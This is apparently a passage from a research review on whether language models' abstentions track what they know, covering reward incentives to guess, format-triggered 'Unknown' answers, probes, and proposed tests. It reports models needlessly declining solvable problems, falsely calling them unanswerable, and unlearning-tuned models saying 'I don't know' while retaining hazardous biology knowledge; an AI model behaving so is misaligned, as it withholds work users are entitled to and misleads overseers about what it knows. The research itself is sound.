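The model clearly became better at telling the two kinds of question apart. Much of that ability was easy to bring out, since five worked examples in the prompt raised the untrained model's first figure to 59.2%, though it then declined 23.2% of answerable questions. But the reward doesn't teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, and may even discourage it. On an answerable problem, the reward subtracted 1 point for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer, so a model that couldn't solve the problem would do best to guess.

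Frontier models still answered too readily in the last broad comparison that penalized errors. AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall published in November 2025, adds a point for a correct answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and gives zero for abstaining. Che and colleagues count at least 33 of just over 36 models with negative scores, which means those models gave more wrong answers than right ones and would have scored higher by always abstaining. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8 out of 100. The count doesn't cover models released in 2026, and a negative score doesn't show whether a model lacks information about its errors or has learned to answer regardless.

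## Evidence that abstention follows wording and format

If rewards can teach a model to answer regardless of what it knows, other parts of post-training might teach it to decline in the same way. The best evidence for this comes from experiments where a model stops answering a question it can solve after researchers change the text around it. These experiments build on the older idea that post-training mainly teaches a style of replying.

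### Post-training as a change of style

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later tuning teaches it which format to use when responding to users. They tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, and people judged its responses at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. Only 13 of the examples showed refusals of all or part of a harmful request, yet the tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. These were safety refusals, but the result suggests that a model needs few examples to learn to decline.

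Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for this style in individual tokens. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B respond to 1,000 prompts. For each token in a response, they gave the base version all the preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the chat version's choice. That token was the base version's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions often included words such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry", and the two versions differed most at the start of a response.

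A decision to decline might show up as only one or two changed tokens, even though those tokens can determine the whole reply. Once the chat version has written "I'm sorry, but I don't", the base version will probably continue the sentence the same way, so the remaining tokens count as unchanged.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how shallow the changes from post-training are. They trained Llama 2's base model to imitate the chat model, changing only the output layer, which converts the final activations into next-token scores. This removed all unsafe and toxic responses on their tests, but recovered on average only 58% of the chat model's gain in school mathematics and 78% of its gain on TruthfulQA. Post-training therefore changes more than style, although refusing harmful requests seems to be one of the easier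 things to add.

A change to the output layer can still use what the model knows. If h is the list of final activations, retraining the layer adds Δw · h to the score for "sorry", where Δw is the change in that word's weights. If h contains information about whether the model has the answer, Δw can use it just as a probe would, which is the kind of connection the elicitation account predicts. But Δw could just as easily use information about how rare a name is.

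*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent version of the hypothesis, with the same ambiguity. It measures the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use a particular model. Base models often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores in mathematics, translation and instruction following. Post-trained models reached the same scores with far shorter programs, sometimes only kilobytes long. By this measure, post-training mostly makes existing abilities easier to reach. But "decline if the name is rare" and "decline if I lack the answer" could both be short programs, so program length doesn't show which rule a model has learned.

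The style account is compatible with elicitation, since a real knowledge signal could trigger a learned phrase for abstaining. Evidence for the rival account has to show what triggers the phrase.

### Adding an "Unknown" option

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised in 2026 with newer models), Ling, Liu and colleagues tested models on logic problems that each give some facts and a conclusion to judge. They took 500 problems from FLD, a set of artificial statements that require up to 20 steps of deduction, and 500 from FOLIO, which uses more natural language. Half the conclusions were true and half were false. The models first chose between "True" and "False", then did the same problems with "Unknown" as a third option, which was never the right answer.

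The last column below divides the correct answers by all the answers the model gave when it had three options.

| Model and problems | Correct, two options (%) | Correct, three options (%) | Declined (%) | Correct among answers given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4 | 53.0 | 42.4 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0 | 75.4 | 19.4 | 94 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9 | 23.2 | 69.4 | 76 |
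| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2 | 72.0 | 22.2 | 93 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5 | 54.1 | 38.6 | 88 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0 | 79.2 | 15.4 | 94 |

On average, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points and the models declined 34.5% of the problems. The effect was stable. Moving "Unknown" to a different place in the list changed the rate of declining by at most 4.1 points. When the researchers repeated the declined problems three times, the models declined 66% of them every time.

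Replacing "Unknown" with "Triangular" or "Cerulean" changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. In one response, the model wrote that it would choose "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Ling and colleagues conclude that the extra option itself triggers abstention and that models may have learned to imitate its surface pattern.

However, the models didn't choose which problems to decline at random. With three options, the answers they gave were right more often in every row, about 91% of the time overall, compared with 79% when they had to answer everything. Wrong answers fell from about 21% of all problems to 6%. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing, the models score better with the third option whenever an error loses more than about 1.4 points. A user who badly wants to avoid errors might accept the loss of overall accuracy.

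### The instruction also changed

The two-option prompt asks whether the conclusion is true or false, and the three-option prompt adds "undetermined" ("uncertain" for FOLIO). The versions with random words keep the three-option instruction, so a model can work out that "Cerulean" must stand for "undetermined". These versions show that the word "Unknown" isn't necessary for abstention, but they don't show that a meaningless option causes it.

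In another experiment, which comes closer to testing the option alone, Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth option on four multiple-choice tests without changing the instruction. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, and no model chose "Unknown" on more than 7.4% of the questions in any test. Telling the model that the answer may be undetermined could therefore explain much of the effect on the logic problems.

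The multiple-choice results support the broader claim that abstention depends on format. GPT-5.4-nano got about half the questions right on LogiQA, a multiple-choice reasoning test, but chose "Unknown" for only 5.6% of them. On FLD, it got 62% right when given two options and chose "Unknown" for 69% when given three. If the model abstained based on how likely it was to be right, we would expect it to abstain more often on LogiQA, where it was less accurate, than on FLD.

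The third option also makes the logic problems harder. With two options, a model that can't prove the conclusion can reasonably choose "False". With three, it has to determine whether the facts contradict the conclusion or leave it undecided.

In one example from the paper, the premises are that Jack is either an employee or a wage earner, that all wage earners are human, and that Jack is either a human or a phone. The conclusion is that Jack is a thing and an iPhone. The answer key lists "False", which follows if "either … or" means exactly one of the two, because Jack must then be human and can't be a phone. GPT-5.4-nano reasoned only that Jack doesn't have to be an iPhone, and chose "Uncertain". Ling and colleagues regard the reasoning as correct and the final answer as the mistake. But the answer fits the reasoning, which shows only that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises,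 not that it is false. If the only options were "True" and "False", a model that reasoned no further would probably choose "False" and be marked correct.

In another example, adding "Unknown" as a third option seems to have cut the reasoning short. With two options, GPT-5.4-nano combined five facts to prove that Kendra is presidential. With three, it found no fact that directly stated one of the steps it needed, and chose "Unknown". The format clearly affected the result, but by changing the reasoning, and "Unknown" fairly described where that reasoning had stopped.

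These examples count against the claim that the models work out the right answer and then override it in their last layers. To test this claim, Ling and colleagues used a separate classifier to check which answer the reasoning behind each abstention supported. It supported the right answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. They acknowledge in their appendix that this evidence can't establish on its own that the right answer survived.

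### How many declined problems the models could solve

When Ling and colleagues took the third option away and had the models answer the problems they had declined, the models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%. Suppose that the model knows the answer to a share α of these problems and flips a coin on the rest. Then

0.66 = α + (1 − α)/2

α = 2 × 0.66 − 1 = 0.32

Out of 100 declined problems, the model would know the answers to 32 and get another 34 right by luck. The share it knows ranges from about 5% to 67% across models and problem sets. The lowest share is for GPT-5.4-nano on FLD, where the forced answers were no better than guesses, but this combination also had the most abstention.

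Ling and colleagues call the 32% a strict lower bound, but it assumes that the model guesses on the other problems and gets half of them right. If partial reasoning lets it get 60% of them right, α falls to 15%. In the follow-up prompt, they also told the model to pay more attention and said that the problem could be reasoned out. The model may therefore have worked out some of the correct answers only on this second attempt.

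The researchers also asked the models why they had declined to answer. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and problem set, the models chose the explanation that the problem was objectively unanswerable over the one that they had found it too difficult. This was false, since every problem had an answer. But "Unknown" in these tasks means that the facts don't settle the question, so a model that chooses "Unknown" and then calls the problem unanswerable is giving the same answer twice. The result shows that the models stick to a mistaken judgement about the problem, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can report their own ignorance.

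Two further results suggest that the problem, as well as the prompt, affects whether the models decline to answer. They chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of problems whose facts leave the conclusion open, compared with 34.5% of solvable ones. They also declined more often when proofs had more steps (a rank correlation of 0.32), although the rate could exceed 20% even for proofs of one to three steps.

These are also deduction problems with all the necessary facts in the prompt, so they don't test whether a model can tell which facts it remembers. Moon's experiment with OLMo comes closer to testing that because it used factual questions. OLMo declined nearly all of them when the prompt offered "I abstain" as a reply.

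The exact percentages may not hold for the public versions of the three commercial models either. Ling and colleagues used copies that a partner company hosted on its own hardware, and warn that these performed very differently from the public versions.

### Comparing base and tuned models

If tuning teaches models to decline in response to a format, base models should respond to it less. Ling and colleagues compared three versions of Olmo 3 7B using the logit lens, which applies the output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which answer they make most likely. They measured how much the log-probability of "UNKNOWN" rose, relative to the other two answers, when the prompt offered it as an answer. Averaged over the last eight layers, the rise was 13.9 in the instruction-tuned version, 4.7 in the base version and 0.6 in a version trained from the base by reinforcement learning alone.

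This points to instruction tuning, but some rise is expected. The prompt names the new answer and explains when to choose it, so a model trained to follow instructions should respond more strongly. The prompt format also differed, since the base version received plain text and the other two received chat format. And the measurement doesn't show how often each version would decline.

The comparison on Google's Gemma 4 counted abstentions by base and tuned models of four sizes. In the two smallest sizes, the tuned models declined more solvable problems than the base models did. On FLD, each percentage point of accuracy gained from tuning came with 0.8 to 1.5 points more needless abstention. As size increased, the rate of needless abstention fell in the tuned models and rose in the base models, and the two rates were nearly equal at 26 and 31 billion parameters.

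Ling and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning induces the effect and larger model size reduces it. The rising rate in the base models complicates this conclusion. A large base model chooses "Unknown" on solvable problems about as often as its tuned version, so post-training can't be the only source of the behaviour. A model could also learn how people use an "Unknown" option from the many exam questions and logic exercises in pretraining text.

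### A readable signal that does not match behaviour

A 2026 test of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also gives the rival account some support, because the model's activations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions but its abstentions didn't. The test used the 3,369 questions of the SelfAware dataset. About 70% are answerable questions from existing tests, and the rest are unanswerable questions about matters such as the future or personal opinion. A probe on the model's fifteenth layer separated them with 97.4% accuracy, averaged across the two groups. But the model declined 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones.

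The researchers then measured how far each question's activations lay toward the unanswerable side. On average, the unanswerable questions that the model answered lay slightly further that way than the ones it declined, the opposite of what we would expect if this signal controlled abstention.

The real gap may be narrower than the measured one. The two groups of questions came from different sources, so the probe could succeed by detecting differences in wording or topic, and the researchers didn't compare it with a classifier that saw only the text. A model might also decline an answerable trivia question because it doesn't know the answer, while a thoughtful reply to a matter of opinion may count as answering. A small language model sorted the replies, and the researchers checked only 15 of its labels by hand. They tested one model, and because they didn't steer it, they can't say whether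 the signal affects behaviour.

### A feature that writes the first word of a refusal

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, dated November 2026, adds the missing interventions, on the tuned version of Qwen3 1.7B. The researcher asked the model 784 factual questions, including 488 about events after its training data supposedly ended.

| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
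|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts from before the cutoff | 89 | 54 | 0 |
| Obscure facts from before the cutoff | 51 | 102 | 0 |
| Facts from after the cutoff | 95 | 246 | 147 |

Qwen got 156 of the earlier questions wrong without declining any of them. It declined only questions about recent events, nearly all of which name a year, and its refusals usually began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". A recent date therefore seems necessary for Qwen to decline, and not knowing the answer isn't enough. But the date alone doesn't determine whether Qwen declines. Among recent questions that it either declined or got wrong, a probe on its activations predicted which it would decline with 87.0% accuracy, compared with 77.4% for the best classifier that saw only the question.

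The researcher then used a sparse autoencoder trained on Qwen's base model to look for the features behind these refusals. Feature 2191 mainly raises the probability of "As" and its equivalents, including Chinese ones. It was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of wrong answers. For each of 30 questions that Qwen had got wrong, amplifying the feature just before the reply made a typical refusal opening the most likely first word.

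However, only about 30% of the full replies became refusals, compared with 37% when the researcher forced Qwen to begin with "As" without changing its activations. Asked who directed the film *Emilia Pérez*, Qwen originally named the wrong person. After a similar shift along the probe's direction, it began "As of 2024" and then named a different wrong person. The feature apparently controls the opening word, and the rest of the reply depends on ordinary text prediction.

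Pushing Qwen away from refusal turned most refusals into wrong answers, so the refusals weren't hiding facts that Qwen knew. Nearly all its correct answers stayed correct. When the researcher pushed correct answers strongly toward refusal, the opening changed, but about half still gave the right fact afterward. This is good evidence that how Qwen declines is separate from what it knows. It doesn't show what produces the refusal opening, because the interventions acted on the last step before the first word.

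The feature appears in an autoencoder trained on the base model, which suggests that pretraining had already formed it, though perhaps only as a way to begin a sentence with "As". Unlike the features for known and unknown names in Gemma, it has no clear connection to whether the model recognises anything. Each intervention on Qwen used only 30 questions of a given kind, and Qwen itself graded the replies, although other models mostly agreed with its grades.

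By contrast, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B declined 97.5% of the recent questions that it didn't answer correctly in the same study, and its activations carried a much stronger signal of correctness than Qwen's. On PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame, a probe on Llama's activations beat the best question-only classifier by 24.9 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for Qwen. Most of this advantage remained after the researcher removed the questions Llama had declined, so the probe was detecting more than upcoming refusals.

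Model size doesn't explain the difference, since a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had an advantage of only 5.8 points. The researcher suggests Llama's post-training does. Meta had trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it answered confidently but wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma 2 describe no such stage. If this explanation is right, the training may have strengthened the model's signal of what it knows, as well as connecting it to the model's replies. But the models also differ in their pretraining, and the study included no base version of Llama, so the signal could have been stronger before this training.

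## How to test whether abstention reflects knowledge

An assistant that declines because it doesn't know the answer often gives the same replies to ordinary questions as one that reacts to a question's obscurity, wording or format. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to find or create questions where the causes lead to different replies.

Any such test needs a reliable way to recognise abstentions. Che and Li checked their automatic labels against two human annotators on 574 replies. The labels had a balanced accuracy of 0.94, which is the average of their accuracy on abstentions and on other replies. This is enough to detect a large effect, but labelling errors could account for a difference of a few percentage points between two prompts.

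### Making the model answer

The easiest test is to make the model answer the questions it declined, then compare its accuracy on them with its accuracy on the questions it chose to answer. If the model declined because it didn't know the answers, it should do little better than guessing on them. If the prompt's format made it decline regardless of the question, its forced answers should be about as accurate as its other answers.

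The correction for lucky guesses on true-or-false problems extends to any chance g of guessing right. If the model's accuracy is s, the share k of questions it knows is

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

In an example with invented numbers, a researcher gives assistant A 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions, so g is 0.25. The assistant declines 400, and the researcher then makes it answer those too.

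| Questions | Number | Correct | Accuracy | Share known, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 600 | 510 | 85% | 80% |
| Declined | 400 | 120 | 30% | 7% |

A seems to know the answers to only about 27 of the 400 questions it declined. This result alone doesn't show that A declines because it lacks knowledge, since an assistant that declined any question that looked obscure could produce the same numbers.

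The correction is also rough. If A can rule out one wrong option on every declined question, its chance of guessing right is 33%, so an accuracy of 30% suggests it knows none of the answers. Open-ended questions need a correction too, because a model that doesn't know where someone was born may guess right by naming a large country. Researchers could estimate g by asking the same question without the person's name and counting how often the model's default guess is right.

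The follow-up by Ling and colleagues on declined true-or-false problems comes closest to this test, but its prompt may have improved the answers. Every question, not just the declined ones, should therefore include the prompt that forces an answer.

Forcing a model to answer is better at exposing false abstention than at confirming real abstention. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared methods of unlearning, or removing chosen knowledge from a trained model, on questions about hazardous biology. One method tunes the model to say "I don't know" about the chosen material. The tuned model often declined open-ended questions but still answered multiple-choice ones with high accuracy, so the tuning had changed its replies without removing the knowledge.

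### Comparing risk at the same coverage

A model can make fewer errors simply by answering fewer questions, so researchers consider coverage and risk together. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

If A answered all 1,000 questions, it would make 370 errors, a risk of 37%. Declining 400 of them reduces its risk to 15% at 60% coverage. Declining 400 at random would have left the risk at about 37%, so A's choices are much better than chance.

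Now suppose that further tuning makes A decline 700 questions and lowers its risk to 10%. To find out whether A has become better at choosing which questions to answer, a researcher needs its earlier risk-coverage curve, which shows the risk at every level of coverage. The researcher can draw this curve by sampling 20 replies to each question from the earlier version, counting the abstentions, and ranking the questions by that count. If the 300 questions that the earlier version was least likely to decline already had a risk of 10%, the tuning only made A more cautious.

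The AUROC of the same ranking doesn't change if the model becomes equally more cautious about every question, as long as their order stays the same. If a researcher has only one decision per question, a rough version is

AUROC = (1 + share of wrong answers declined − share of right answers declined) / 2

where "wrong" and "right" refer to the answers the model gives when it has to answer. A declined 280 of the 370 questions it gets wrong and 120 of the 630 it gets right, so its AUROC is 0.78. This version depends partly on how often the model declines, so the ranking from repeated replies is better.

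If the elicitation account is right, A should have lower risk than a classifier that sees only the text of the questions, at the same coverage. If A declines only questions that look obscure, a good classifier should match its risk.

Even an excellent risk-coverage curve doesn't establish self-knowledge. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 8B on records of which questions eight different models had answered correctly. Qwen then judged whether Llama 3 70B's responses were correct. At a risk of 5%, Qwen's judgements allowed 30% more coverage than Llama's own token probabilities did. Qwen had no access to Llama's activations, so it must have relied on what it had learned about the subject and about the kinds of answers that models get wrong.

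### Changing the wording but not the knowledge

A researcher can ask the same question in two ways and check that the model can answer both versions when forced. If it then declines one version and answers the other, something in the wording must have affected its decision, because a lack of knowledge can't explain the difference.

Rewording a question can also change what the model can recall, as the rare names for video games did in Che and Li's experiment, so a higher abstention rate under a rare name could be appropriate. A fair comparison uses only questions that the model gets right under both names. If it still declines more of them under the rare name, it is responding to the name's unfamiliarity even though it knows the answers.

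A test that adds an "I don't know" option needs a control that replaces it with something irrelevant. Ling's study used random words, but the instructions revealed what they meant. Gu and colleagues used a better control. They put "I don't know" last among five options, then replaced it with the sentence "I like the weather in California". Models that had undergone one family of unlearning methods often chose the last option in both cases.

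The researchers then shuffled the position of the option. After one of these methods, the model chose "I don't know" 19.2% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 17.7% of the time, close to the 20% expected from picking at random. Most of the apparent admissions of ignorance therefore came from a preference for the last option. These methods had badly damaged the models' general abilities, so an ordinary assistant may not behave this way, but the control is easy enough to include in any such test.

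Another simple test is to ask the same question again. In the same study, a model that had gone through unlearning and then "I don't know" tuning declined 63.4% of the questions the first time, but only 26.2% both times. When a model abstains and then answers without any new information, that suggests the abstention had little to do with knowledge. Abstaining both times doesn't show the opposite, because a model can repeat a habit as consistently as it can report a real gap in its knowledge.

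### Two models that know different things

A stronger test uses two models and the questions that only one of them can answer. Both models receive the same text, so a rule based only on how obscure a question looks should lead them to decline the same questions. If each model instead abstains based on its own knowledge, it should decline the questions that only the other can answer.

The table sorts the same 1,000 questions by whether assistant A from the earlier example and a second invented assistant, B, know the answer. It also shows how many questions A declines after tuning that taught it to decline obscure-looking questions, and how many it declines after tuning that connected abstention to its own knowledge.

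| Who knows the answer | Questions | A declines, obscurity tuning | A declines, knowledge tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 467 | 7 | 24 |
| Only A | 40 | 20 | 3 |
| Only B | 40 | 20 | 37 |
| Neither | 453 | 353 | 336 |
| All | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |

Under either tuning, A declines 400 questions, 27 of which it knows. Its expected accuracy on the questions it answers, and on those it declines, is therefore the same under both tunings, so forced answering can't distinguish them. The 80 questions that only one of the models knows distinguish them clearly. After obscurity tuning, A declines half of the questions only it knows and half of those only B knows. After knowledge tuning, it declines 3 of the questions only it knows and 37 of those only B knows.

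The researcher has to test B as well. Suppose that A declines 30% of the questions only A knows and 70% of those only B knows. This looks as if A were following its own knowledge, but the questions only A knows might just look easier. If B also declines 30% and 70% of the same questions, it is mostly declining the ones it knows, and the questions' appearance is the better explanation. Averaging the two models' results cancels this effect:

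own-knowledge effect = ½ × [(a_B − a_A) + (b_A − b_B)]

Here A declines a share a_A of the questions only A knows and a share a_B of the questions only B knows. The corresponding shares for B are b_A and b_B. In this example, the effect is ½ × [(0.7 − 0.3) + (0.3 − 0.7)] = 0.

The test needs many questions because models of similar size tend to know the same things, so few questions will be known to only one of them. With 40 questions of each kind and abstention rates near 50%, the difference between one model's abstention rates on the two kinds has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Researchers also have to check each model's knowledge with several attempts per question. If they use a single attempt, many of the questions that "only A knows" will be ones that both models get right half the time, but that A happened to get right and B happened to get wrong.

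Passing this test would show that abstention depends on something specific to the model. That something could still be familiarity with a name, because models trained on different text also recognise different names.

### Whether a model predicts itself best

Several studies have made similar comparisons between models, using predictions instead of abstentions. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tuned models to answer hypothetical questions about their own behaviour, such as what the second character of their reply to a given prompt would be. They trained Llama 3.1 70B on facts about its own replies, and trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, compared with 31.8% for GPT-4o. When the models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama scored 36.6%. Each model predicted its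 own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results.

The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by tuning it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without training it to predict its new behaviour. On prompts where the behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

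These results are evidence that a model can use information about itself that its training examples don't supply, but that information needn't include a sense of what it knows. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model works out internally what it would reply and then identifies the second character. Predicting whether an answer will be correct is harder, because that also depends on the truth, which the model can't determine from its reply alone. The advantage also disappeared on a different task, where Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether a question such as "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate at predicting this about Llama.

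Later work has mostly drawn narrower conclusions. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model predicts itself better than other models predict it, but attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions and doesn't take it as proof that the model is aware of its own processing. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) criticises the original comparison for not controlling for how similar the two models' internal predictions are, since a near-copy of a model might predict it almost as well as it predicts itself.

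*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes comparing two models that see the same evidence. One model writes a sentence, then both estimate its sampling temperature (how random the choice of words was) from the prompt and the sentence. If the first model is no more accurate than the second, it could be judging the text just as an outsider would.

Xiao and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B had no advantage over another model in predicting its own correctness. They trained Llama and Qwen2.5 72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer correctly, and the accuracies were 77.6% and 78.2%. But Llama gets 78.3% of these questions right, so always predicting "correct" would do about as well. The two accuracies therefore can't show whether either model has useful information, and AUROC would be a better measure.

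*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the two-model design. The researchers trained probes to predict whether tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly. Some probes used the model's own activations, and others used another model's activations for the same question. Over whole test sets, a model's own activations usually gave little or no advantage. The researchers suspected this was because the models agreed too often, with both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions.

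They therefore trained the probes on all the questions but scored them only on those where the models differed. The model's own activations now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which would fit a signal that appears as the model retrieves a fact.

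The advantage is real but small. In a version of the analysis that also included a larger Qwen model, the published figures imply that probes on a model's own activations had an average AUROC across layers of only about 0.50 to 0.57 on factual questions where the models differed. The scores may be low partly because Ashuach and colleagues labelled each question from a single answer, so some disagreements between models are due to luck. They also found that names and nouns alone accounted for much of the probes' success over the full range of factual questions. They measured what probes can detect, so the study doesn't show whether abstention depends on the same information.

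### Teaching or removing one fact

Researchers can also change what a single model knows and check whether its abstention changes. Suppose they invent a composer, and an assistant declines to answer both "Where was she born?" and "Who taught her?" They then train the assistant on texts that give her birthplace but never mention her teacher. The training includes no questions or abstentions.

If abstention depends on whether the assistant knows the particular fact, the assistant should start answering the question about her birthplace but keep declining the one about her teacher. If it depends on whether the name is familiar, the assistant should start answering both. If it depends on the form of the question, the assistant should keep declining both.

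The texts must vary in wording enough for the model to learn the facts and not just memorise sentences, as *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) stresses. That paper uses made-up biographies in which no fact follows from another. Using invented people also avoids a problem with editing real facts, which the model may or may not already know. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) checks whether the model knows a fact by asking about it in several ways. According to *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024), only 18% of the edits in a standard collection changed something that Llama 2 7B Chat already knew.

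Luo and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning can also reduce abstention in general. The researchers therefore need comparison questions about other invented people who don't appear in the training texts. Suppose abstention falls from 80% to 30% on the facts the model learned and from 80% to 55% on the comparison questions. Only 25 of the 50 percentage points can then count as an effect of learning the facts.

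Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*. They taught three assistants 542 facts about fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, then asked 258 questions that the assistants still couldn't answer. Some questions were about other events in or after those years. Others were about tiny details of the events the assistants had learned about, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. The table shows the share of these questions on which the assistants abstained.

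| Assistant | Before training | After training on the events | With general preference data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0% | 69.0% | 83.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 77.1% | 62.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7% | 72.5% | 74.8% |

Llama and Olmo became more willing to answer questions about things they hadn't learned, as they would if abstention depended on familiarity. But the training also taught abstention directly. About 40% of the examples about the events rewarded the model for declining unanswerable questions, while others penalised it for declining questions about the new facts. The results therefore can't show what learning the facts alone would have done. *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning* (2024) has the same limitation. It varies the number of paraphrases to make invented facts more or less familiar, but then trains the model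 to say "I don't know" about the unfamiliar ones.

The elicitation account predicts that removing a fact from a model will make it abstain more. Gu's group tested an unlearning method called RMU, which scrambles the model's activations on the chosen material. The model declined fewer of the biology questions after RMU (1.36%) than before (1.85%). For example, after RMU it made up a description of Vioxx, a painkiller whose maker withdrew it because of heart risks.

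This is weak evidence against the elicitation account. The original model rarely declined these questions, so it may have had no link between knowledge and abstention for the unlearning to reveal. Scrambling the activations could also destroy any signal the model uses to detect what it doesn't know. Questions about hazardous biology are a poor choice because a model may refuse them on safety grounds. A better test would remove harmless facts from a model that often declines similar questions when it doesn't know the answers.

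Researchers also need evidence other than abstention that the model has lost the fact. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) treats refusal as a sign of successful removal, assuming that a modern tuned model that doesn't hallucinate will decline to answer what it doesn't know. Relying on that assumption here would be circular, because it is what the test is meant to check. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, warns that a model can refuse to answer while its knowledge remains intact.

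A wrong answer doesn't prove that unlearning has removed a fact, because the model may still give the right answer a substantial probability, as *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) points out. Even complete removal may not lead to abstention. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the term "machine unlearning", a model retrained without the relevant text may give a plausible wrong answer, or may still answer correctly because the fact also appears elsewhere in its training data.

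### Changing the stated penalty

If a model compares its chance of being right with the penalty for an error, telling it that the penalty is higher should change which questions it declines. If abstaining earns no reward, the threshold formula implies that the model should answer a question it gets right 80% of the time when the penalty is 1 or 3, and abstain when the penalty is 9.

Researchers first estimate the model's chance of getting each question right by making it answer repeatedly, using a prompt that doesn't mention a penalty. They then state different penalties and find the chance at which the model switches from declining to answering. If the model uses a good estimate of its chance of being right, this threshold should follow the formula. If mentioning a penalty only makes the model more cautious, it should decline more questions whatever its chance of being right, including many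 that it almost always gets right.

Both explanations predict the higher overall rate of abstention that Kalai and colleagues found in frontier models, so that result isn't evidence for one over the other. Experiments that change the reward during training don't test whether a model can apply a new penalty stated in its prompt, because the model can learn one rate of abstention for each reward without having that ability.

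A model might also fail because it can't turn a penalty into a threshold, so some prompts should state the threshold directly. An overconfident model will answer too often at every penalty, but its switching point should still rise with the penalty. Researchers can check whether the model responds to the number or the tone by describing a tiny penalty in alarming words and a large one in mild words.

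### Comparing a base model with its tuned version

These tests can all show what a tuned model does, but the elicitation account is also about the base model. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers usually put a few example questions and answers in its prompt. If some of the answers are "I don't know", they show the model that this reply is possible and suggest how often to give it. If those answers all follow questions about obscure people, they also teach the model to decline obscure questions.

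A fair comparison gives the base and tuned models the same examples in plain text, then gives the tuned model those examples in its chat format to measure the effect of the format. It should also vary how many examples answer "I don't know" and which kinds of questions get that answer. Because the examples can easily change how often a model abstains, AUROC or risk at the same coverage is a better comparison than the abstention rate.

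One useful control is to attach "I don't know" to randomly chosen examples, as Jha and colleagues did in training. If the questions the base model declines are still mostly ones it can't answer, it probably acquired that tendency in pretraining. If it declines at random, it may only be copying the examples, so this failure is weak evidence about what it could do.

Tuning can also change which questions a model can answer, so researchers should measure knowledge separately in the base and tuned versions, or use only questions that both can answer or neither can. A base model that abstains sensibly may have learned part of this behaviour from refusals in its training text, which may include some written by earlier chatbots. Models with public pretraining data are especially useful for this comparison because researchers can search the data for refusals.

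### What different results would mean

The conclusions in this table assume that the researchers have used the controls for each test.

| Pattern of results | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| Forced answers to declined questions are about as accurate as the other answers | Abstention doesn't follow knowledge on these questions |
| Forced answers are near chance, but a classifier that sees only the question chooses equally well | Abstention is useful, and the question's difficulty or obscurity could explain it |
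| The model declines more but has the same risk-coverage curve | Training made it more cautious without improving its choices |
| Wording or format changes abstention but not forced accuracy | The prompt causes some of the abstention, though knowledge may still affect the rest |
| Each of two models declines mainly the questions that only the other knows | Abstention depends on something specific to the model, which may be knowledge or familiarity |
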